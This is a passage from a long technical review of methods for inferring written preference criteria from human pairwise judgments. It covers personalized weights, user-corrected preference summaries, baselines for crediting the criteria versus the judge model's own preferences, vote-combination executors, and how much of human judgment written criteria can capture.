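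As in their model for the whole dataset, z is the feature's value and x is the difference in length, but each rater now has a personal coefficient. The researchers assume that these coefficients follow a bell curve around the crowd's average, βⱼ, with standard deviation τⱼ. A large τⱼ means raters disagree a lot about the feature. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model.

Coefficients estimated from a few choices per rater would vary even if all the raters had identical tastes. The researchers therefore fitted a separate regression for each rater, recorded how uncertain each coefficient was, and estimated how much variation remained after allowing for that uncertainty. As a check, they split the raters into two halves and ranked 31 features by disagreement within each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, so the amount of disagreement about a feature is fairly stable.

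Raters disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or lists. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. On a bell curve with these values, about 19% of raters would have a positive coefficient, meaning they prefer paragraphs. The paper gives 18%, and the difference is probably due to rounding. This percentage is calculated from the assumed bell curve, not by counting people who consistently chose paragraphs.

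Direct, practical suggestions had an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.22. By the same calculation, only about 4% of raters would dislike them. Because nearly all raters value practical advice, though to different degrees, a single criterion for everyone does much less harm here than for lists.

To test whether personal weights help with prediction, Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to the less active half of the raters. For each of the more active raters, they then adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs and lists, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted choices in the rest. The adjustment starts from the crowd's average and moves further from it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a rater's own choices suggest a coefficient of +0.50, but with a standard error of 0.84, twice the spread among raters. The rater's choices then get a weight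 of 0.42²/(0.42² + 0.84²), or one fifth, and the combined estimate is

0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (−0.37) = −0.20.

The model still predicts that this person prefers lists. If more choices halved the standard error to 0.42, both sources would get equal weight, and the estimate would become slightly positive.

With 16 conversations, the adjustment raised AUC on held-out conversations by 1.1%, or about 0.01. The gain is statistically significant, but its size was limited because the feature is active in only 16% of pairs and most raters agree with the crowd about it. When the researchers had only a few conversations per rater, it helped to pick those in which the responses differed most in format. A developer could likewise show new users a few pairs that differ mainly in whether they use lists.

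Movva and colleagues adjusted only this feature partly because it is harmless. Someone who receives paragraphs instead of lists loses little, whereas a chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could create an echo chamber. They also found that the dataset has too few judgments per rater to estimate many personal weights at once. Their only held-out test of personal weights was on this feature. The criterion came from thousands of other people, and the individual's choices determined only how strongly to apply it.

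### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues also start from a shared list of scales, but they let people see and change what the model infers from each choice. The list has ten scales for films, including emotional depth, action and humour, and ten for moral dilemmas, including privacy and respect for tradition.

Suppose someone chooses *The Color Purple* over the spoof *Meet the Spartans*. The system selects the three scales on which the films differ most, relative to each scale's range. It turns each difference into one of five phrases, from "prefer to skip" through "are indifferent to" to "love". The person might see "You love emotional depth" and "You aren't into humor intensity". The second inference would be wrong for someone who loves comedies but has already seen this one, which can't be inferred from the choice alone.

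In one version of the system, the person can keep or remove each statement. In another, they can change its level, for example from "aren't into" to "love". Each level corresponds to a number, with indifference at zero, and a removed statement also counts as zero. For each scale, the system averages these numbers over all the times it displayed that scale. The averages form a list θ̄, which summarises what the person has said about their own tastes. The system then looks for the weights θ that minimise

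prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term rewards weights that fit the person's choices. The second penalizes large weights, to keep the model from overfitting a few choices. The third pulls the weights towards the person's corrections, and μ controls how strongly. If μ is zero, the model learns from the choices alone.

The researchers tested the system with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After five practice rounds, each person made 20 choices, answering either "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" or "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" About a third of the participants in each study only made choices. For this group, the researchers compared a model that used the ten scales with one that used ten random directions in the embedding. The others also gave feedback in one of the two forms, and the researchers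 compared the scales with and without that feedback.

The study measured success in three ways. The first, accuracy, is the share of a person's choices that the model predicts correctly after learning from that person's other choices. For the second, participants who had given feedback saw two summaries of their preferences, one from each model, and said which they preferred on a six-point scale. For the third, all participants rated one prediction from each model for accuracy, usually on pairs where the two models disagreed. In the table, positive numbers mean that the scales did better than random directions, or that feedback did better than no feedback.

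| Comparison | Accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for summary | Rating of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | | | |
| Scales vs random directions | +8.1 | not tested | +1.46 |
| Keep or remove vs no feedback | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Change level vs no feedback | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| **Films** | | | |
| Scales vs random directions | +6.8 | not tested | +2.17 |
| Keep or remove vs no feedback | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
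| Change level vs no feedback | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the −0.7 for films.

Principal component analysis is a harder baseline to beat than random directions. The scales predicted choices better than principal component analysis for moral dilemmas but only about as well for films, so using readable scales didn't reduce accuracy. Because the two methods performed similarly on films, the scales' advantage over random directions there may come from concentrating on large differences between films, whether or not anyone can name them.

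With only a handful of choices to learn from, the model with feedback did much better than the one without, but the gap closed as the choices accumulated. This is encouraging for inferring one person's criteria, because a few corrections can partly substitute for more choices.

### When people approve of a worse description

For moral dilemmas, both kinds of feedback improved all three measures. Keeping or removing statements increased accuracy more, but people responded more favourably to the summaries and predictions when they could change the levels.

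The disagreement is more serious for films. Keeping or removing statements did not improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries and rated the predictions as more accurate, perhaps because they recognised their own corrections. Someone who has just removed "You aren't into humor intensity" will probably prefer a summary that doesn't list humour among their dislikes, even if they then reject most comedies. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words, which could explain why feedback had a larger effect on the summaries for films than for dilemmas.

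The measures also don't cover exactly the same models. Participants judged summaries and predictions that the system produced during the session. The researchers calculated the accuracy figures using settings they chose afterwards from other participants' data, because the original settings had made the gains look smaller. The new settings should have helped accuracy, so they don't explain why it failed to improve for films. Each person also rated only one prediction from each model, on pairs chosen partly because one of the models was confident, so the ratings are little evidence of how often the models are right overall.

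A person's approval of a constitution therefore can't replace testing it on their later choices. Approval may still matter, since people might reasonably want a chatbot to follow the preferences they endorse, including some they don't always act on.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test their 15 scales for chatbot responses on people's choices. Those scales would probably be harder to correct than the film scales because they overlap more. The other scales account for about 46% of the variation in a typical chatbot scale, compared with about 17% for a typical film scale. Someone who chooses a short answer and then sees statements about conciseness, clarity and efficiency may find it hard to say which was the reason.

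### Showing past judgments instead

A language model can also predict a person's choices from examples, without anyone writing down criteria. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who compared responses from HH-RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each rater made 100 judgments per task, choosing A, B or neutral. The researchers set aside 60 of each 100 for testing and drew one to eight examples from the other 40. A model read the examples and predicted whether the rater would have a preference on a new pair and, if it predicted one, which response the rater would choose.

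Besides the rater's verdicts, some prompts included the reasons the rater gave aloud while watching a replay of their session, or the software's record of what they had looked at and for how long. The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of model without any examples from the rater. The spoken reasons gave the largest gains, while the records of on-screen behaviour often made predictions worse.

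The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, so a typical gain is smaller. But luck alone is unlikely to explain it, because there were 1,260 predictions per task for each combination, which puts the standard error of each accuracy figure at about 1.4 points. The researchers used only one random selection of examples for each rater and combination, so they don't know how much another selection would have changed the results. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current ones.

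This approach avoids guessing a rater's criteria, but it leaves the rater nothing to read or correct. If a model predicts that someone will prefer the longer answer, the eight examples in its prompt don't show whether it based the prediction on length or on detail. The success of the spoken reasons suggests that a verdict leaves out useful information that people can supply, but explaining their verdicts takes raters extra time.

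Predictions were less accurate for raters who often disagreed with the others, and these are the people who would gain most from personal criteria. How often a rater chose neutral also affected the predictions, especially for helpfulness. Raters' use of neutral was fairly consistent across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.73, but only ten raters did both. A model may predict someone's judgments better by learning how often they choose neutral, without learning anything about what they value in a response.

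### Asking for a description

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared predictions based on prompts people wrote to describe their preferences with predictions based on their choices. As few as two choices were as informative as a prompt, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. The gap between the two methods was widest for people whose choices resembled the Allais paradox, in which preferences between gambles shift in ways that the standard theory of rational choice rules out. Preferences that don't follow a simple rule may be especially hard to describe in writing.

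Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared recommendations based on written profiles of people's preferences with recommendations based on histories of their interactions with items, such as which ones they had viewed. When the histories were short, the written profiles gave much better predictions than collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. The profiles remained competitive as the histories grew.

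These results may be compatible. Collaborative filtering relies on overlap between people's histories, so it has little information to use when someone has viewed only two or three items. A method that uses the options' content can learn more from each choice. The quality of the text also matters, since a detailed profile may include much that a person would leave out of a short prompt.

Cruz and colleagues also had a language model convert the profiles into a short table of readable features, much like a personal list of criteria with a value for each. The table kept most of the profiles' predictive information, but it worked best when combined with the full profile and the interaction history.

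## When criteria predict new judgments, how much of the credit is theirs?

In most of these experiments, a language model with preferences of its own applies the criteria. Developers train chatbots on human feedback, so a model asked to pick the better of two responses will often agree with people whatever criteria it is given. Suppose a constitution consists of one line, "prefer the response that mentions a lighthouse". Hardly any response mentions one, so the model will mostly choose by its own preferences and may still match the raters on 70% of pairs. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly credit the constitution for the model's accuracy.

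### The same model without the list

The obvious way to check how much the criteria contribute is to run the same model on the same pairs without them. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored 68% with an inferred constitution, above the 50% expected from guessing but below the default judge's 73%.

The personal constitutions that Findeis and colleagues inferred for two Chatbot Arena users also look less successful under the same check. GPT-4o matched 93% of one user's 12 choices on average when it used a constitution inferred from those same choices. The default judge matched 10 of the 12, or 83%, so the constitution accounts for about one more match. For the other user, who made nine choices, the scores were 94% with the constitution and 89% with the default judge, a difference of about half a choice.

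In a fair comparison, only the list of criteria changes. The baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) comes close. The same judge model sees the prompt and both responses without the criteria, and is told to consider as many factors as possible and to reason before deciding. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the judge with criteria had to choose at random wherever no rule applied, while the default judge could use its own judgment on every pair. That instruction may explain some of the constitution's deficit.

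In other studies that make the comparison, lists usually help a little. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) infers criteria from preference data. These criteria raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 6.5 points to 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, gained only 1.2 points on the original RewardBench, where its accuracy was already about 94.6%. In both cases the list removed roughly a quarter of the judge's errors. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of chatbot responses in 47 languages, detailed guidelines written by people improved preference accuracy by 2.5 points on average, so a gain of two or three points from an inferred list is reasonable.

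*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) defines a good list partly as one that improves a judge's predictions compared with the same judge's predictions without it. But the paper's headline improvement, from 65.0% to 68.6%, compares lists before and after a step that removes criteria the preferred response doesn't usually satisfy better than the other response. The judges had a list in both cases, so the difference can't show what the list itself contributes.

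### Preferences the model doesn't share

A simple calculation shows why ordinary preferences are a weak test. Suppose a model follows the list on 30% of pairs, where the list is right 65% of the time, and uses its own judgment on the rest. If its own judgment matches these raters 72% of the time, it will score

0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 72% = 70%,

two points below the default judge. Now take raters with the opposite preferences, whom the default judge matches only 28% of the time, and a list that is again right on 65% of the pairs where the model follows it. The score becomes

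0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 28% = 39%,

a gain of 11 points. Both lists are equally accurate where the model uses them, but one appears slightly harmful and the other clearly useful.

Findeis and colleagues consider reconstruction accuracy most informative when the raters' preferences oppose the model's or are unrelated to them. Reversed labels are an example of the first case, and arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs, are an example of the second. Arbitrary preferences are the harder test because a model can't predict them from a general hint such as "pick the worse response."

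Another control is to give the model a list of irrelevant rules, which shows how far its own preferences affect its answers when the prompt tells it to follow rules. Henneking and Beger tested their irrelevant rules on three datasets.

| Held-out pairs | Irrelevant rules | Criteria from the original method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses against rewrites that follow known principles | 62.5% | 92.0% |
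| Responses with clearly different quality ratings | 47.0% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary harmlessness data | 56.6% | 60.7% |

On the ordinary data, the model scored 6.6 points above chance with irrelevant rules and 10.7 points above chance with inferred ones, so more than half of the apparent success required no relevant criteria. Henneking and Beger treat the 56.6% with irrelevant rules as roughly chance, though luck alone would rarely produce it on 500 pairs. They suggest that the 62.5% in the first row arose because the model tended to avoid harmful responses, even though they had told it to set its own judgment aside.

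In the middle row, the model did set its own judgment aside, and the inferred criteria made a large difference. But the comparison doesn't include a default judge, so it doesn't show whether the criteria were better than the model's own judgment. A default judge might have scored well over 71% on pairs with such a clear gap in quality.

### How votes become a verdict

Clifford and colleagues studied the executor by keeping the criteria fixed and varying the method for combining them. They used three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small GPT-5.4-nano. In each of the 18 pairings of dataset and model, that pairing's model proposed the criteria, applied them one by one, and served as the language-model executor.

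The algorithm from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI) produced 100 criteria from the training pairs. The researchers then built a constitution of 30 by repeatedly adding whichever criterion most improved a majority vote on those pairs. They tested it on 128 held-out pairs from AlpacaEval, or 400 from each of the other two datasets.

All the executors except the language model use only the annotator's votes. The simplest is a majority vote. Another is a priority vote, which follows the most accurate criterion that applies to the pair.

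An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. In the table, + means a criterion favours the response the rater chose, − means it favours the rejected one, and 0 means it doesn't apply.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | + | + | + | + | + | − | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Criterion 2 | + | + | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + | − | 3 of 5 |
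| Criterion 3 | 0 | + | − | − | + | − | + | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Majority vote | + | + | tie | − | + | − | + | − | 4.5 of 8 |
| Priority vote | + | + | + | + | + | − | + | − | 6 of 8 |

The majority vote is right on pairs 1, 2, 5 and 7. It ties on pair 3, which counts as half because a coin toss would be right half the time, so it scores 4.5 out of 8, or 56%. The priority vote uses criterion 1 for the first six pairs and criterion 2 for the last two, and scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. The whole difference comes from pairs 3 and 4, where weaker criteria cancel or outvote the best one.

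The example favours the priority vote because one criterion is much better than the others, and because the ranking uses the same eight pairs as the test. A majority vote does better when criteria are about equally good and make different mistakes. If three criteria apply to every pair, are each right 65% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right 72% of the time.

A list of criteria doesn't determine how to combine them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose that a list supports a verdict only if every permitted way of weighting its criteria produces the same winner. On pair 4, a large weight on criterion 1 favours one response and equal weights favour the other, so the list supports neither.

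They tested whether language models stay within this limit. Six models were given the exact votes of five criteria and told to answer "underdetermined" whenever the votes conflicted, without using majority rule. Depending on the model, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model picked the same response in both orders, and it was always the one majority rule would choose.

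Models that reasoned before answering made only two such mistakes in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing rule. When the instructions didn't say how to make the trade-off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the rule it had added. A language model that reads a list of 30 criteria has the same gaps to fill, and whatever it adds doesn't appear in the constitution.

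### What the executor adds

Clifford and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over the 18 combinations. A decision tree and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, learn from the training pairs how to combine the votes. The criteria in the last two columns come from ICAI+, which also rewrites weak criteria.

| Executor | ICAI, training | ICAI, held-out | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, held-out |
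|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

With ICAI criteria, the language model scored 64.5% on held-out pairs and the majority vote 60.7%. The language model did better in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other. The two agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. These averages imply that the language model was right in about 57% of their disagreements.

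Clifford and colleagues suspect that the language model fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, in which case some of the model's accuracy isn't due to the constitution. In the most striking example, a majority of GPT-5.4-nano's own votes on the criteria matched 59.0% of judgments on PRISM, but the model matched 69.3% when it read the same criteria as a list and picked a response directly.

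Two other things could explain part of the gap. First, the researchers chose the criteria to suit a majority vote on the training pairs, and the vote's accuracy fell by almost nine points on new pairs. When they chose criteria by ICAI's usual ranking instead, the language model's held-out advantage shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4. (The averages in this comparison differ slightly from those in the main table.) Second, the language-model executor's prompt has a separate place for the user's question, and the annotator's doesn't. If the annotator saw only the responses, the language model had information that the votes lacked.

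The paper doesn't report results for a default judge, which would help to show how much the criteria contribute. The earlier experiments give a rough estimate for GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. In the larger test with reversed labels, its default choices matched 34% of the reversed judgments, and therefore about 66% of the original ones. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, it scored 64% with an ICAI constitution and 68% with an ICAI+ one. The test pairs differ, but these figures give little sign that either constitution helped.

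Results for two of the PRISM constitutions also suggest that very different lists can get the same score if the executor's own judgment makes up for what they lack. DeepSeek v3.1 produced criteria about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini produced criteria about inviting further discussion and giving practical cash-flow advice. Each model scored about 66% with its own list. The gap was somewhat larger under a majority vote, which scored 65.2% with DeepSeek's list and 60.8% with GPT-4o-mini's.

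### Why a decision tree can't easily count votes

A decision tree could in principle represent any way of combining votes, so its low score is surprising. Clifford and colleagues offer a partial explanation. By their lemma, if d is odd, any tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote of d criteria needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves (the endpoints of its paths, each containing a prediction).

The proof takes the case where every criterion votes for either A or B. Consider a leaf that predicts A. The path to it must have found at least (d+1)/2 votes for A. If it had found fewer, all the unchecked criteria could vote for B and make the prediction wrong. That leaves at most (d−1)/2 unchecked criteria, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. Altogether, 2^(d−1) patterns have a majority for A. Dividing the two numbers gives at least

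2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

leaves that predict A.

With 29 criteria, that is 16,384 leaves, far more than the 520 or 800 training pairs in each dataset could fill. A priority vote over 29 criteria needs only 59 leaves, two for each criterion and one for when none applies. Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority votes, and with ICAI+ criteria the trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. The lemma applies only to exact majority votes, so a smaller tree could still approximate one. It also doesn't establish that a majority vote is the right rule.

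### Better criteria, nearly the same score

ICAI+ tests each candidate criterion on up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or its accuracy is too low, usually below 55%. It rewrites criteria of mediocre accuracy, usually between 55% and 65%. The new version often adds an exception, as in "provides concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". In a separate comparison, votes using rewritten criteria were more accurate than votes using criteria that had only been filtered.

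Across the 18 combinations, the individual criteria's average coverage on held-out pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, and their average accuracy from about 60% to 62%. The majority vote improved from 60.7% to 64.6%, and its agreement with the language model rose from 73.4% to 78.4%.

The language model improved by only one point, from 64.5% to 65.5%, and almost all of that gain came from AlpacaEval, which has the smallest test set. On the other two datasets, its average accuracy hardly changed, while the majority vote gained about three points on each. The language model's remaining lead over the majority vote comes entirely from GPT-5.4-nano; across the other five models, the two executors are level on average. This pattern makes sense if the language model had been compensating for weak criteria, but both executors could also be approaching the limit of how predictable these judgments are.

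A simple vote that performs as well as the language model is useful because anyone can check how the vote reached its result, but that doesn't mean the criteria deserve all the credit. One ICAI+ criterion favours the response with "the most correct and complete essential information", and an annotator that applies it does much the same job as a default judge. The annotator's instructions also include the line "When uncertain, choose the one that fits better overall". A majority vote of 30 such criteria could partly be the default judge's opinion counted 30 times. Researchers could check this by measuring how often each criterion's votes match the default judge's choices.

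### Do two models read a criterion the same way?

Clifford and colleagues also used all six models as annotators with the same criteria. When two models both judged a criterion applicable, they chose the same response 72.2% of the time for ICAI criteria and 73.0% for ICAI+. (The paper's summary gives the 73.0% figure for ICAI, but its tables and results section match the figures here.) When a single model repeated the task on ICAI criteria, its answers matched 80.5% of the time, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

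Two models therefore disagreed on about 28% of these votes, while one model disagreed with itself on about 20%. Roughly 70% of the disagreement between models could come from that inconsistency within a single model. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, accounts for another part. Without it, average agreement between models is about 75% for ICAI criteria and 76% for ICAI+. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed on 81% of votes for ICAI+ criteria, about as often as a model agrees with itself. The written criteria leave room for interpretation, but capable models differ less in how they read them than the headline figures suggest.

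Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they read a criterion as people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave several automatic judges identical criteria. On all seven sets of graded human ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. For chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same responses, the three main language models matched the human rating exactly in 39% to 55% of cases, while a predictor that gave every response the same ratings did so in 60%.

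Clearer wording may not fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria made judge models agree more with one another but no more with people. So the better agreement between executors under ICAI+ would be poor evidence of improvement by itself. The more accurate majority vote is stronger evidence.

Pan and colleagues studied judgments in which people had scored two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also picked an overall winner. Their rule predicted that a response would win only if it scored better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using each rater's own scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Using the average scores of three other raters, it was wrong in 28.8%. Some raters may have adjusted their scores to fit their overall choice, which would make the 0.6% too low. Even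 so, a clear rule for combining criteria can make many wrong predictions if the annotator scoring the responses sees them differently from the person whose choice is being predicted.

### How certain is a score of 66%?

GPT-4o's 66% on the small AlpacaEval test with reversed labels is an estimate from 65 pairs. If a predictor is right with probability p, the standard error of its score on n independent pairs is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. Here that gives

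1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 65) = 0.115,

so the interval runs from about 54.5% to 77.5%. For the same score, the margin is 8.2 points with 128 pairs, 4.6 with 400 and 1.7 with 3,000.

Repeating an experiment reduces this uncertainty only if the test pairs change. Findeis and colleagues averaged six runs and say they made a new random split for each. But on the original labels, GPT-4o's default score had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across the runs. With fresh sets of 65 pairs, chance alone should produce about 5.5 points. The runs therefore probably used nearly the same test pairs, so their average is not much more certain than a single run.

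The intervals Clifford and colleagues report, such as 64.5% ± 2.0, have a similar limitation. They measure variation across the 18 combinations as though these were independent, but the six models for each dataset shared the same test pairs. Adding more models would narrow the interval without showing how well the constitutions would predict other judgments.

Comparing two methods pair by pair is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because only the pairs where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose a model scores 66% on 400 pairs without a list and 69% with one. The list corrects 38 of the model's mistakes and introduces 26 new ones, a net gain of 12 pairs. The standard error of the gain is about √(38 + 26)/400, or 2 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to +7 points.

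### What a result should include

A useful report of this experiment would include the default judge's 66% alongside the 69%, as well as the 38 corrections and 26 new mistakes. It would name the models that discovered and applied the criteria, and describe how the executor turned the criteria into a prediction, including how it handled conflicts and ties. Clifford and colleagues recommend reporting all three components because changing any of them can change the same list's score. The report would also include the interval for the gain, which contains zero here. Excluding zero with the same three-point gain would take about 680 pairs.

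## How much of human judgment can written criteria capture?

A constitution that predicts 66% of someone's choices misses the other 34%. The misses can have four causes, which may act together.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The judgments are noisy | The same rater judges the same pair twice and often switches |
| The search missed some criteria | More searching finds criteria that raise held-out accuracy |
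| The annotator or executor does a bad job | Another annotator, prompt or executor does better with the same list |
| The preference resists wording | A model trained directly on the texts beats every list, even after researchers rule out the other causes |

### Judging the same pair twice

No list of criteria can predict random variation in a rater's choices. If a rater would choose response A on a given pair with probability p, two independent verdicts will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible prediction is always the more likely choice, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

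Suppose a rater judges many pairs twice, a few weeks apart, and the verdicts match on 68% of them. The rater may favor one item in every pair with 80% probability (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), in which case the best possible predictor would be right 80% of the time. Or the rater may be certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would limit the predictor to 68%. In general, if the verdicts match on a fraction r of the pairs, the highest possible accuracy lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. Raters who remember their first verdict will tend to repeat it, which makes both limits too high.

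Comparing different raters is no substitute, because two people can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent.

### Programs, written criteria and trained models

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the other three causes. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, covering 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. The researchers used existing outcomes rather than collecting new ratings, such as whether a software project accepted a code change, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many upvotes a joke received. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The rest come from totals, mostly likes and other engagement with news organisations' tweets.

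The researchers trained three kinds of predictor on the same outcomes. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The second adds written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for mathematics, and a language model scores each text on each criterion. Both use a trained model to combine the scores. The third, called the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, fine-tuned on the texts and outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and used whichever version did better.

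They then calculated the share of the full model's signal that the criteria capture:

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For joke upvotes, the two AUCs are 0.721 and 0.760. Subtracting 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, from each leaves 0.221 and 0.260, and the first is 85% of the second. Movva and colleagues' 67% is the same kind of ratio. Neither percentage is the share of judgments predicted correctly.

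Spangher and colleagues report that written criteria capture at least 85% of the signal in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures match the field medians in the table below, which come from the AUCs for the 28 tasks with a usable full model. "Written criteria" here includes the programs, and shares are capped at 100%.

| Field | Tasks | Programs only | Written criteria | Range across tasks |
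|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 61% | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 68% | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 55% | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law | 2 | 65% | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 30% | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 38% | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 3 | 36% (two tasks) | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper also describes humour as highly articulable, even though it falls in the lower group. Humour is at the top of that group, one point below law and 19 above fiction, and it stands out because a program can check so little of it. However, one of the two strongest criteria for joke upvotes was "virality/shareability", and scoring a joke on this is close to predicting its upvotes directly. Some of humour's 85% may therefore come from the model's own ability to predict what people like.

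Both law tasks in the table concern only public comments on proposed US regulations, because the researchers withdrew a patent task after finding that its input revealed the answer. The 27% for fiction comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four forums with different rules. The criteria had an AUC of 0.606 on the four forums together but 0.837 on the books forum alone, so a low share can result from mixing groups with different standards.

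### Removing misleading clues

The full model may do well for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. On a question-and-answer site, for example, an answer's position on the page helps predict its votes. Spangher and colleagues call this a spurious variable and had to remove such variables before they could attribute the full model's advantage to unstated preferences.

A criterion can predict human judgments without measuring the quality of the work. Three tests were used to find such criteria. The first scrambled the words of a text to see whether the criterion still predicted the outcome, which would suggest that it was measuring length or vocabulary. The second compared texts that were alike in something that might explain the outcome, such as date or topic, to see whether the criterion still worked. In the third, a language model judged whether the criterion measured the quality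 of the work or just the circumstances in which it appeared. To check the tests themselves, a footnote mark was added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. The tests detected the mark and flagged none of 112 genuine criteria.

The researchers deleted some clues from the texts, such as automatic notices and signatures. For very common clues, they compared only texts that shared them. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the clues could predict and subtracted that part.

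For story upvotes, subtracting the effect of 70 variables lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 for written criteria. This was one of only three tasks, out of 13, in which the full model still beat the criteria after the subtraction. The researchers consider the correction too harsh to be evidence against the gaps in the other ten, because it can also remove real quality. For instance, if longer stories tend to be better, removing the effect of length removes some of what readers liked.

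However, the shares in the table use the full model's AUC before this subtraction, so they may overstate what the criteria miss. The 61% median for peer review comes from predicting which papers ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted. In that task, the subtraction lowered the full model's AUC from 0.777 to 0.654, just below the criteria's 0.668, and the researchers don't regard the gap as settled.

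Timing is another problem for story upvotes. A story's posting time and place in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model achieved using the story's text. Controlling for timing reduced the gap between the full model and the criteria from 0.097 to 0.037, and comparing only stories with similar places in the thread reduced it by about 30%. Some of the apparent preference for certain stories is therefore probably due to the advantage of posting early.

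### Estimating what the search missed

Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of undiscovered criteria using capture-recapture, a method from the study of animal populations. If 40 of a naturalist's last 100 catches belong to species not caught before, many species probably remain to be found, whereas if only one does, the survey is nearly complete. Here each criterion counts as a species, and different wordings of the same idea count as one.

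Let N be the number of criteria proposed in the last round of searching, and f₁ the number of those that were new. The estimated chance that the next proposal will be new is μ = f₁/N. The bound is then

value of unfound criteria ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ) + s × v.

G is the improvement in AUC from the search so far. The main text defines it as the gain from one round, but the calculations use the gain from the whole search. The ratio μ/(1 − μ) is the undiscovered part of the pool divided by the discovered part. The last term allows for s rare criteria, each worth up to v.

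For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the first term is 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009. Adding this to 0.665 gives a ceiling of 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792. The researchers leave the last term out of the ceiling and instead calculate how much a single missed criterion would have to add to close the remaining gap. For stories, it would have to add 22 times as much as the best round of searching did.

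The calculation assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers calculated the bound at earlier points in seven searches and compared it with what the rest of each search added. According to the main text, the bound held at all 30 points, but the results in the appendix show that it held at 18, with two borderline cases. It held more often from the third round onwards, at 13 of 16 points.

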